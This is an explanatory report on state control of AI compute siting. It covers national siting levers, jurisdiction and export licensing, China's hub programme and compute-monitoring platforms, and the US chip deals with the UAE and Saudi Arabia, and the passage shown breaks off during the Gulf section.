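# State-Directed Siting of AI Data Centres and National Control of AI

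## What is compute siting, and what can a state control through it?

Compute siting is the choice of where to build the data centres that supply the computing power, or compute, for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. Companies own most compute and usually pick the sites, but governments have a growing say. They control land and permits, connect sites to the electricity grid, pay subsidies, commit to buying capacity, and decide which countries may import the most advanced chips. China steers construction towards designated regions, and the Gulf states offer energy and capital in return for American chips. The European Union selects sites for very large facilities, while the United States promotes building at home and licenses chip exports.

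The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* lists several reasons a government may want data centres on its soil: quick responses for nearby users, local jobs and investment, and the ability to enforce rules on the machines and manage access to them. The World Bank points out that compute trades easily across borders, so a country can rent it from elsewhere instead. Renting does not give the country legal authority over the building, and hosting gives it less than governments often assume.

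### Chips, clusters and megawatts

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia's H100 and its later Blackwell series are the best-known examples; Google, Amazon and China's Huawei design their own. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, puts the H100's release price at $34,000 and the power draw of a typical AI chip at about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven.

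Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips. Engineers join them into a cluster, a network fast enough for all of them to work on one job. The chips sit in racks about two metres tall. One of Nvidia's standard racks holds 72 of them and draws over 100 kilowatts, around ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so AI data centres pump liquid coolant past the chips and release the heat outdoors through large chillers.

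A data centre is the building or campus that houses the clusters along with their power and cooling equipment. Its operator, the company that runs it day to day, may be neither its owner nor its main customer. The industry measures a data centre's size in megawatts, because where a large one can go depends on electricity more than anything else. A thousand megawatts, or one gigawatt, is roughly the average consumption of Seattle. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need about that much, and Epoch AI estimates the site's cost at $32 billion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the record for a single site's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

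Few countries generate enough electricity to copy the American build-out. Epoch AI expected AI data centres in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average American generation and 2.5% of China's, but 25% of Japan's, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. Any of these countries can still host a few gigawatt-scale sites, which may be enough for a government that wants one frontier-capable facility under its own law.

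### Measuring what a site can do

Chips differ in speed, so a count of chips is a poor measure of capacity. Analysts convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total performance. A chip with three times the H100's peak speed counts as three. The conversion depends on numerical precision, since chips run faster on less precise numbers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* compares peak speeds at 8-bit precision, where an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. At 16-bit precision, long the standard for training, it performs about 10^15. The world's stock had reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

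The amount of computing that goes into a model is a product of four numbers:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, has a combined peak of 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, it achieves 4 × 10^19. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it performs about 3 × 10^26 operations.

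That is close to the frontier by public estimates. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records as of mid-2026 was for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations on roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. The example cluster would need 145 days to repeat it. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so developers have probably done larger runs since without publishing figures. Data centres have also grown. Epoch AI estimates that the one Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity. At the same utilisation, it could repeat the Grok 4 run in three weeks.

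An official who knows a site's power supply and chip type can calculate an upper limit on how much training it could do in a given time. The official can't tell from this whether the site is training models at all, because the same chips can be used to run models that answer users' questions.

### Why training can go almost anywhere

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on large amounts of data. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. The newsletter essay *Nowhere to hide* describes training as tens of thousands of chips working in step for weeks. The chips constantly exchange data with each other, so they need to be close together or have very fast links, but they exchange almost none with the public. Training produces a file of weights, which the developer can copy to any other data centre. A training site can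 therefore be far from any user, in a desert or on a steppe, as long as it has power.

Distance from the user limits inference for some uses. A vehicle that relies on a remote model to steer, or a video game that generates its scenes as the player moves, cannot tolerate a long delay while a signal crosses an ocean. Distance matters much less for chatbots, although planners often apply the same reasoning to inference in general. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York and four times as long to reach Tokyo, but a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer, so users would not notice the difference.

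Customers far from a data centre do have problems, but these have more to do with queues, prices and law than with distance itself. Satariano and Mozur (2025), in a New York Times report in the NZ Herald, describe Qhala, a Kenyan start-up that rents chips outside Africa to build a model for African languages. Its staff do their heavy work in the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and traffic is lighter. Capacity and data protection are reasonable grounds for a government to want inference for its citizens to run within its borders. Speed alone justifies this only for real-time uses.

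### The levers governments use

A siting lever is a power that a government uses to influence where data centres go. Permits, land, grid connections and power prices affect whether a company can build in a place and how soon. Subsidies and tax relief lower the cost. A government can also act as an anchor customer by committing in advance to buy a large share of a data centre's capacity, and lenders will then fund a project they would otherwise refuse. Export licences influence siting abroad by controlling the supply of chips to other countries. *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (International Center for Law and Economics, 2026) lists permitting, grid expansion, available power, capital markets and pooled demand as the areas where European policy has real leverage, and argues against excluding providers by nationality.

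Britain, South Korea and India use different methods to influence where data centres are built. In January 2025 the British government announced AI Growth Zones, where it promises developers faster planning decisions and help with power connections, and chose Culham in Oxfordshire as the first. South Korea offers incentives, but since 2024 it has also required new users that want ten megawatts or more to undergo an assessment of their effect on the grid, which pushes data centres away from the crowded region around Seoul. The country also has a national infrastructure plan that covers both public and private compute, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). India's government supports demand by subsidising compute for domestic users, which gives anyone who builds there a better chance of finding customers.

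These levers are strongest at different times. Before construction, the host has to compete for the project because the company can take it to another country. Once a site worth billions of dollars is built, the company cannot leave cheaply, and the host's bargaining position improves. That position weakens again as the chips age. Epoch AI found that a leading AI chip drops out of frontier training a median of 3.9 years after its release. A host that wants to stay near the frontier must therefore get new chips every few years, and each purchase gives the exporting state another opportunity to set terms.

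### Four points of control

A government can use policy to bring a data centre into its country. Its control over the computing done there then depends on who has authority over the territory, the data centre's owner or operator, the chip supplier, and the model's developer.

The host state, on whose territory the data centre stands, can send inspectors, demand reports, cut the power or seize the equipment. It can do all this without the owner's consent, but these powers alone don't reveal what the chips are computing. The operator holds the customer accounts and administrative passwords, and can suspend a customer within minutes. The operator's home state, where it has its headquarters, can order it to do so. The chip supplier decides who receives the next generation of hardware, subject to its government's export rules, but has much less influence over chips it has already delivered. The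 developer chooses which models to train, tests them and holds their weights.

One company rarely fills all of these roles, and Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This division of roles has little political effect at New Carlisle, because Amazon and Anthropic are both American and the site is in the United States. It matters more in a deal reported by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), in which the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Japan has authority over the operator, the United States over the chip supplier, and China over the developer.

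In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Zoe Jay Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu measure how often different countries hold these positions. They split "compute sovereignty" into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies whose chips are inside. Their scheme leaves out the developer. They checked the customer websites of nine cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, and recorded which chips each provider offered where. Their unit of analysis is the cloud region, a group of large, interconnected data centres that a provider offers to customers as one location.

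They counted 225 cloud regions at the end of 2024, of which 132 had AI chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* puts those 132 in 33 countries, while some other press accounts say 32. Only 24 of the 33 countries had chips suitable for training, and the other nine had chips suitable only for inference. The OECD, which publishes a related dataset, classes chips such as the H100 and Google's recent TPUs as able to train models, and smaller ones such as Nvidia's T4 as able only to run them. Brazil was the only South American country with an AI cloud region, and South Africa the only African one.

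| | United States | China | Europe | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI cloud regions on the territory | 26 | 22 | 27 (EU only) | 57 |
| AI cloud regions run by companies from there | 87 | 39 | 6 | outside the census |

Of the 87 regions that American companies ran, 63 were abroad. The European Union hosted slightly more regions than the United States, but European companies ran only six. If sovereignty means domestic data centres under domestic operators, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have it. Requiring domestic chips as well would leave only the United States and China, the two countries that *Just 32 countries have an AI data center* (Keegan, 2025) reports as hosting chips from domestic suppliers. The paper also puts the American share of AI chips at 95.5%, which is probably a share of regions, since it matches 126 of the 132. Even Chinese providers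 used Nvidia chips in all but three of their 19 regions abroad.

The census has two weaknesses, which bias it in opposite directions. It covers only large providers from three places, so it would miss a local company in India or Japan, and this makes foreign dependence look deeper than it is. It also counts regions without weighting them by size, so a site with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. Using customs records, Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. In the census, those countries have 20% and 17% of the regions. Many countries therefore have some training-class chips, but very few have enough for frontier training.

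*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines who operates 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, using data up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with a stated AI purpose. Domestic companies operated 11% by value. These figures are rough because investment is a loose proxy for compute, Chinese projects are under-reported, and no operator could be identified for projects worth 36% of the total. India and South Korea were among the countries with over $10 billion of projects and no identifiable American or Chinese operator, so foreign operation is common but not universal.

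### Whose law applies

International law gives states more than one basis for authority over a data centre. A state may regulate conduct on its soil under the territorial principle, and its own citizens and companies wherever they act under the nationality principle. Germany and the United States therefore both have authority over an American-run data centre in Germany. Richardson and colleagues stress that whether either state can actually control it depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states.

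The best-known use of the nationality principle is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which Congress passed while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails on a server in Ireland. The act requires a provider within American jurisdiction to hand over data in its possession or control when it receives a valid warrant or comparable order, even if the server is abroad. The provider can ask a court to set the order aside in some cases, for example where the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure would break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. The newsletter essay *Sovereign Compute* recounts that in June 2025 a representative of Microsoft France confirmed under oath in the French Senate that the company could not guarantee protection from American authorities for data stored in France.

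The act covers the disclosure of data, under a legal order in a particular case. That data could include a model's weights or the records of a training run, but the act contains no power to halt the run or inspect the building. It does not give Washington command of every American data centre abroad, although people sometimes cite it as if it did. Export controls can go further. In June 2026 a US export-control order made Anthropic temporarily switch off its two most capable models for users worldwide. Axon Partners Group's *The Sovereignty Paradox* takes this as proof that a foreign government can withdraw access to frontier AI. The order applied to the developer, so a customer's choice of data centre offered no protection.

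Some governments have concluded that having a data centre on their territory does not give them enough control. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* reports that many now insist on full operational control of cloud services, and in some cases on majority local ownership. American vendors have responded with "sovereign" products. A Stanford study of these products, summarised by CIO Dive, found that they meet a real need for operational control but deepen reliance on the vendor. OpenAI's version, for instance, can widen local access to its models but gives the buyer no further control over the underlying systems.

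### How an export licence works

An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled item to a named destination or user. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, licenses AI chip exports. It publishes a list of controlled items with technical thresholds, which has included advanced AI chips since October 2022. An exporter checks the chip against the list, then the destination, recipient and intended use. If the combination requires a licence, the exporter applies, and Commerce reviews the application with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Commerce can approve, refuse, or approve with conditions, such as security standards for the data centre, a ban on resale, regular reports or limits on who may use the chips. Violators can face fines, prosecution and the loss of the right to trade in American technology.

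The rules still apply after a chip's first sale, so moving it from one foreign country to another can require a new licence. They also cover many goods that foreign factories make with American technology or to American designs, which matters because the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

The licence requirement applies to shipments of hardware, so it doesn't cover a customer who only uses the chips over a network. In the Tencent deal, the chips went to a Japanese company in Japan, and Tencent rented remote access to them. In May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment described such rentals as lawful under US rules. Washington can close the gap for future sales by including limits on customers in the licence. For chips already exported without such limits, Richardson and colleagues suggest working through the operators, who still have access to the machines and many of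 whom are subject to US law.

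## How does China direct where data centres are built, and where do they end up?

In February 2022 China launched "East Data, West Computing", a programme to steer data-centre construction from the crowded eastern seaboard to inland regions with more land, cooler air and cheaper electricity. *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* (Irene and Nick, ChinaTalk) reports that the east then had 80% of the country's compute, while the west had 70% of its renewable energy. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) groups the programme with three earlier ones that moved water, electricity and gas across the country.

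The government designated eight regions as national computing hubs and marked out ten clusters within them where large data centres should go.

| Hub | Clusters | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | East, near the capital |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | East, around and inland of Shanghai |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | South coast and its hinterland |
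| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | West, around two very large cities |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | South-western interior |
| Gansu | Qingyang | North-western interior |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | North-western interior |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Northern interior |

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, drew up the programme. The National Data Administration, which began work in 2023, coordinates much of it. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) licenses computing centres and sets targets for the industry. Provincial governments carry out the plan and add their own incentives.

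### The levers

A company that wants to build in a hub has to meet a target for power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a building's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches its computers, so a perfect score is 1. Uptime Institute's *China* (2025) gives the limit as 1.25 in the hubs and 1.3 for large new data centres in general, and calls these targets essential for approval and licensing in key regions. A cold climate makes a low PUE easier to reach, but the 2022 rules offset part of that advantage by setting a stricter limit for western data centres (1.2) than for eastern ones (1.25).

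The rules also limit where a company can build at scale. In principle no province may start a cluster beyond the ten, and the government encourages provinces to close small, old data centres and move their work to the hubs. Data centres in the hubs should use at least 80% renewable electricity by 2030, although operators can meet the target by buying certificates.

MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued jointly with five other agencies, added a requirement for stronger justification of new projects in areas where servers fill less than half of the rack space. It also called for concentrating AI centres in the western hubs and in areas with a solid foundation for AI development. The latter would cover most large eastern cities.

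Provinces control much of the money. They can charge efficient new projects less for electricity and offer them tax relief. Lian (2026) reports that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million in compute vouchers, and has set up a 3 billion yuan technology fund.

The central government also works through companies it owns. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom build data centres and run the networks between them. China Mobile had contracted more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centres by September 2026, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) suggests that China's big technology companies rely as much on state-backed data centres as on their own. Where they do, the state has the powers of the data centre's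 operator as well as those of the host country.

Foreign investors can own data centres outright in only four pilot areas: Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hainan. Elsewhere they must follow restrictive joint-venture rules. None of the four is in a western hub, so a foreign company that builds in those hubs, as the state prefers, has to take a Chinese partner.

### The new five-year plan and the 2 trillion yuan

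The 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, continues the programme and calls for one integrated national computing network. In April 2026 the leadership listed computing as one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, power grids, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes a layout of the original eight hubs and ten clusters plus three new zones that coordinate computing with electricity supply.

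Chinese officials measure AI compute as "intelligent computing capacity", in PFLOPS (10^15 operations per second) or EFLOPS (1,000 PFLOPS). The total reached 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier. The target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua's *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026). Reaching it would take growth of only about 40% a year, so the target implies a sharp slowdown.

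The energy plan for the same period gives the state another reason to push data centres inland. Ma notes that it treats compute as electricity demand to be connected directly to wind and solar farms, which the previous plan did not mention. Inner Mongolia and other inland regions sometimes have to switch off wind and solar plants because the grid cannot use all their output. A nearby data centre can use some of the surplus.

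Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (June 2026) reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on connected data centres, most of them run by state telecom companies. At least 80% of the chips in the data centres would be domestic. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) objected that officials had given the same figure in January 2025, and that the sum was small. The plan comes to about $60 billion a year, while the largest American cloud companies were set to invest $760 billion in 2026.

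Trivium is probably right that the sum is not new money. In January 2025 officials described it as the total investment the build-out would generate, which can include private spending. The objection doesn't apply to the reported chip quota or the role of the telecom companies. The comparison with America also sets one Chinese programme against several companies' entire capital spending. Ma instead compares companies on both sides, and finds that the top American ones spend roughly eight times as much on AI infrastructure as the four largest Chinese ones.

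### Domestic chips

The government has gone further than a quota for data centres that receive state funding. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report, describes guidance that new ones must use only Chinese AI chips if they have any state funding. Regulators told projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and said they would decide on projects further along case by case. A private company in a north-western province suspended a state-funded project designed for Nvidia chips.

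The report relies on two unnamed sources, who did not know whether the guidance applied nationwide or only in some provinces. The guidance could reach very widely, because most Chinese data centres have received state funding. Reuters counted over $100 billion of such funding for AI data centres since 2021. According to Nvidia, its share of the Chinese AI chip market had already fallen from 95% in 2022 to zero.

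This policy reduces the compute available to Chinese companies, at least for now. American sanctions limit the equipment that Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC can buy, and so the number of advanced chips they can make. Tencent told investors that it had wanted more chips in 2025 and could not get them. China Securities Journal (2026) reports that Tencent's capital spending rose by only 3% that year, below its own target. Domestic chips do handle heavy commercial work. At Qingyang in Gansu, a cluster of chips from the Chinese company Enflame processed billions of image requests for a photo-editing app over the 2026 New Year holiday. This was inference, so it does not show that the cluster could train a frontier model.

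In return, the government gets a data centre on Chinese territory with a Chinese operator, Chinese chips and often a Chinese developer. Washington cannot set licence conditions on chips that no American company sold. The policy leaves gaps, because some companies have planned sites in western China that would use Nvidia chips, and others rent compute abroad.

### East or west?

By the end of March 2026 China had 1.88 million PFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity, more than 80% of it in the eight hubs, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Irene and Nick argue that most data centres have gone to the cheaper outskirts of rich eastern cities, which appears to contradict CGTN's account. They use a 2025 ranking of provinces from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT. Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu rank highest, followed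 by Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, and then by Shanghai, Zhejiang and Beijing.

The two findings are compatible because three of the hubs are in the east. Of the ten highest-ranked provinces, only Shanxi and Shandong lie outside a hub region. A data centre in Zhangjiakou serves Beijing and still counts towards the 80%. The official figure therefore shows that the state has concentrated construction in its chosen regions, but not that it has moved construction west.

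More recent figures place western provinces higher than the ranking does. Jiangsu had 88.3 EFLOPS of compute at the end of 2025, including 65.5 EFLOPS of AI compute, according to the Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). Guizhou nearly tripled its total that year to more than 150 EFLOPS, over 90% of it AI compute, according to China Daily (2026). Inner Mongolia had 277 EFLOPS of AI compute by May 2026, about 17% of the national total, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026). A ranking that puts Jiangsu above both must use older data or measure something other than computing speed.

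Inner Mongolia and Guizhou alone thus have about a quarter of China's AI compute. Their share may well grow, since Morgan Stanley expected remote regions to account for about 70% of new data-centre orders, according to China Daily's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026). Although Inner Mongolia counts as remote, a signal from there reaches Beijing in no more than 5 milliseconds, a delay closer to that of a distant suburb than to that of Xinjiang.

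### Does it pay to move west?

The NDRC justified the programme by saying that electricity can make up 70% of a data centre's operating costs, which exclude the building and the chips that dominate spending on AI. Irene and Nick cite an estimate by their colleague Aqib Zakaria that electricity is about 5% of the total cost of a 400-megawatt facility over three years.

A rough calculation supports this. A 400-megawatt facility running at full power uses 10.5 billion kilowatt-hours in three years, which costs $530 million at Inner Mongolia's price of about 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene site costs $32 billion for about a gigawatt. At that rate, 400 megawatts would cost about $13 billion, so electricity adds around 4%. Xinjiang offers green power at roughly a third of the coastal price. If electricity is 5% of the total cost on the coast, moving to Xinjiang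 saves about 3% of the total. Operators in Hami, a city in Xinjiang, report operating costs more than 40% below those in the east, which is consistent with a small overall saving.

Network costs can easily cancel out a 3% advantage. Hanso reports that a private one-gigabit-per-second line cost about 160,000 yuan a month and made up 75% of the total cost of some computing tasks. Some routes are also indirect, with data from Qingyang going west to Lanzhou before heading east. Network costs may be falling. China Securities Journal reported in June 2026 that the annual rental for a high-speed link had dropped to between 200,000 and 300,000 yuan, when it could once exceed a million.

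Network delay rules out only real-time uses, such as remote medicine and autonomous driving, which can tolerate a delay of only about 30 milliseconds. Signals between Hami and Chongqing take about 50. Staffing is a harder problem. A 2021 industry report found that 87.5% of China's data-centre specialists were in the north, east and south of the country. In Hami, a local official said the equipment had arrived before anyone qualified to run it.

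The better argument for building in the west is that it has plenty of electricity available. A company that needs a gigawatt may accept a remote site because no eastern city can connect it to the grid soon, even if the power bill hardly affects its budget. Remote sites suit training and large batches of work that can wait. This argument gives little reason to put small, general-purpose data centres in the desert, but local governments built many of them there.

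### Idle centres and curbs on local governments

Chinese officials usually define data-centre utilisation as the share of racks in use, according to a glossary published by Beijing's city government. A rack counts as used even if its servers are idle. Even by this generous measure, utilisation was only 34% to 41% in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters, according to figures from a Beijing telecommunications association that Hanso cites. The association also found that many western centres were storing data instead of processing it.

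A city in western China built an AI centre more than 20 kilometres out of town and filled less than half of its racks. The installed servers ran at below 30% of capacity, so less than 15% of the planned capacity was in use. Operating costs exceeded 30 million yuan a year. Irene and Nick cite this case from the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, which also reported nearly 150 AI centres in operation in late 2024 and almost 400 more under construction or planned.

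Local officials had reasons to build data centres even without customers. The programme promised poorer provinces a new industry, and Hanso describes subsidies that rewarded construction, as well as property investors who were looking for somewhere to put their money. Technical mismatches made the surplus capacity harder to use. Some tasks from the east need AI chips but reach centres that have only ordinary processors, and others need software that does not run on the local machines.

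Racks can sit empty in Gansu while Tencent is short of chips. According to CAICT's report on AI computing infrastructure (2025), training a large foundation model takes a cluster of at least 10,000 high-end chips, while centres with a few hundred PFLOPS suit smaller models and inference. A surplus of small centres therefore adds little to China's ability to train frontier models. The report also finds that use varies widely between centres, and that those led by local governments or state investment platforms have the most room for improvement.

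Beijing has tried to restrain data centre construction for several years. A plan for 2021 to 2023 aimed to have 60% of racks in use, and the 50% occupancy test followed. BTW Media's *China reins in data centre boom with national cloud platform* reports that in 2025 the NDRC reviewed the sector, set utilisation thresholds and barred local governments from investing in small projects. W.Media's *China to build national cloud service to sell excess computing power* reports that MIIT had by then licensed at least 7,000 computing centres and was planning a national cloud service to sell their spare capacity. Zhongwei now rewards builders only once they have found customers and installed the equipment.

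The central government can choose the regions for data centres more easily than it can stop those regions from building too many, and overbuilding was still a problem in mid-2026. In July, Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) described rumours of guidance on which types of data centre local governments could build. The NDRC pledged the same month to reduce waste in computing infrastructure, according to MLex's *China targets AI infrastructure bottlenecks, pushes AI law under new 5-year plan* (2026). Yet Inner Mongolia alone plans to invest 731 billion yuan, more than a third of the reported national sum, and projects already in operation account for only 7.5% of it.

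### What the Pengcheng platform records

Pengcheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, has a test platform for monitoring and scheduling compute across the country. In spring 2026 it covered 1.37 million of China's 1.88 million PFLOPS, or about 72%. *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) reports that the platform covers all ten clusters and some areas outside the hubs, and shows in real time where capacity is, how heavy the workload is and how much capacity is in use. Deng Qing, a director at the laboratory, told Wang and Wu that work can't be scheduled efficiently without this information.

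"Workload" in these accounts seems to mean how busy a data centre is, and nothing in them suggests that the platform identifies individual jobs. An official could learn that a cluster in Horinger is almost full without learning whether it is training a model or answering users' questions.

Xiamen, a city on the south-east coast, requires operators to report much more than this to its computing platform. The platform's interface specification (2025) says they must list each AI chip by brand and model, name every customer, and state how much of the customer's daily use ran on Nvidia chips and how much on domestic ones. Each day they must also send hourly readings of each customer's chip use, memory and network traffic. They also report contracts, with a code for the type of application.

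With such records, an official could spot a customer whose chips run near full load for weeks with heavy network traffic, which would suggest training. The official could also multiply the customer's leased capacity by its chip use and the hours to get an upper estimate of the compute used. The daily records would not show which model the customer was training or what it could do, which China's separate rules on AI models cover. Wang and Wu do not mention the Pengcheng platform receiving data this detailed.

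Private clusters are probably the largest gap. Xiamen's specification labels every reporting pool of chips "public". MIIT's action plan for computing interconnection uses the same word, and aims to link the public resources of leading companies by 2026 and most public resources nationwide by 2028. "Public" appears to mean capacity offered to outside customers, so it could exclude a cluster that Alibaba or ByteDance keeps for its own models. Such clusters may be part of the 28% of national capacity that the Pengcheng platform does not cover, but no published breakdown shows whether they are.

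MIIT is building a parallel system that could monitor more. The construction plan for its interconnection nodes includes a security monitor that collects real-time business information from compute providers, platforms, scheduling systems and applications. In September 2026 the ministry announced that it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide, but China Daily's report of the announcement does not give a coverage rate or mention private clusters.

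### How many H100s is that?

CGTN gives the 1.88 million PFLOPS at 16-bit precision, at which an H100 performs about one PFLOPS. If the official figures are accurate, China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents in March 2026 and about 2.2 million by June. The June figure is around 13% of the world stock of 17.1 million that Stanford HAI reported. That share is close to Epoch AI's estimate that China received about 10% of the compute delivered since 2022, so the official total is plausible as an order of magnitude.

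This total could still be wrong by a large margin. Under Xiamen's specification, operators should use the top of the range when a chip's rated speed is a range, and the specification has no field for numerical precision. If all operators had reported 8-bit speeds, which are twice as high on many chips, the true total would be about 950,000 H100-equivalents. A Chinese chip that is no faster at lower precision would count for half as much in Epoch AI's 8-bit conversions as it does here.

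The growth rate is another reason for caution. An increase of 177% to 2,185 EFLOPS means the total was about 790 EFLOPS in June 2025. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) puts it at 1,590 EFLOPS by the end of that year. China would have doubled its AI compute in six months, while Nvidia reported no market share there and Tencent could not buy enough chips. Domestic production may explain part of the rise, and some could come from officials counting data centres that earlier totals had missed.

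A national total also does not show how much of the compute is in one place. According to Trivium, Inner Mongolia's 277 EFLOPS is about as much as xAI has at Colossus 1, a single campus in Memphis. Companies have built or planned around 42 data centres in the Horinger cluster alone, and the provincial total does not show whether any one of them could match the 100,000 H100-equivalents that trained Grok 4.

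## What did the Gulf states gain from their chip deals, and what did the United States keep?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have cheap energy, open land and very large state investment funds. But unlike China, they have no advanced chip industry, so their plans for AI data centres depend on American permission to import chips. From 2024 onwards, both countries bargained for that permission with investment, security promises and a role for American companies in the data centres. Since July 2026, the UAE's government and its main AI company have been able to import the most advanced chips without a licence, while Saudi companies still have to apply for one.

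### From Microsoft's stake to a 5-gigawatt campus

The UAE's main AI company is G42, a state-backed group whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser. One G42 subsidiary, Khazna, builds data centres, and another, Core42, rents out computing power. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. American officials had worried about G42's dealings with the Chinese company Huawei, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

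Microsoft was among the first companies to obtain licences for the UAE. In November 2025 it said that licences from the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there, and that licences granted in September 2025 allowed another 60,400. The A100 has about a third of the speed of its successor, the H100, so the total is around 26,000 H100-equivalents. Microsoft runs these chips for its own cloud customers. Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026) puts Microsoft's total commitment to the UAE at $15.2 billion, including a 200-megawatt expansion that Khazna is delivering.

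In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced a much larger deal for a 5-gigawatt campus covering ten square miles, which G42 would build and run with American companies. They reserved its computing power for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The announcement describes the campus as a base for serving the nearly half of humanity that lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE.

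SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* reported a quota for the UAE of 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 would keep 20% for its own data centres, and the rest would go to American companies. The UAE would therefore host a great deal of compute and directly control about a fifth of it.

In return, the UAE promised strict measures against diversion, the transfer of chips to users Washington has not approved. It also agreed to work with American officials to check who the campus's customers are. The White House said at the time that the UAE would build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE.

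The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt project that G42 announced with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Khazna, an Emirati company, is developing the site, and the partners said that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The operators, the chip supplier and the model developer are all American. The UAE can cut off the power or send in inspectors, but it does not choose what OpenAI does with the machines.

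### The first 200 megawatts

Chips arrived slowly. Biden-era licensing rules still applied to both countries, even after the Trump administration dropped a plan to ration chips worldwide. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the export of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors to G42 and to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) says this was enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, which matches the 20% share SemiAnalysis reported.

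The licences came with what the Commerce Department called "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Officials also reportedly held back approval while they pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. The State Department remained uneasy about sending sensitive technology to the UAE, and members of Congress repeated warnings from the intelligence agencies about the country's relationship with China.

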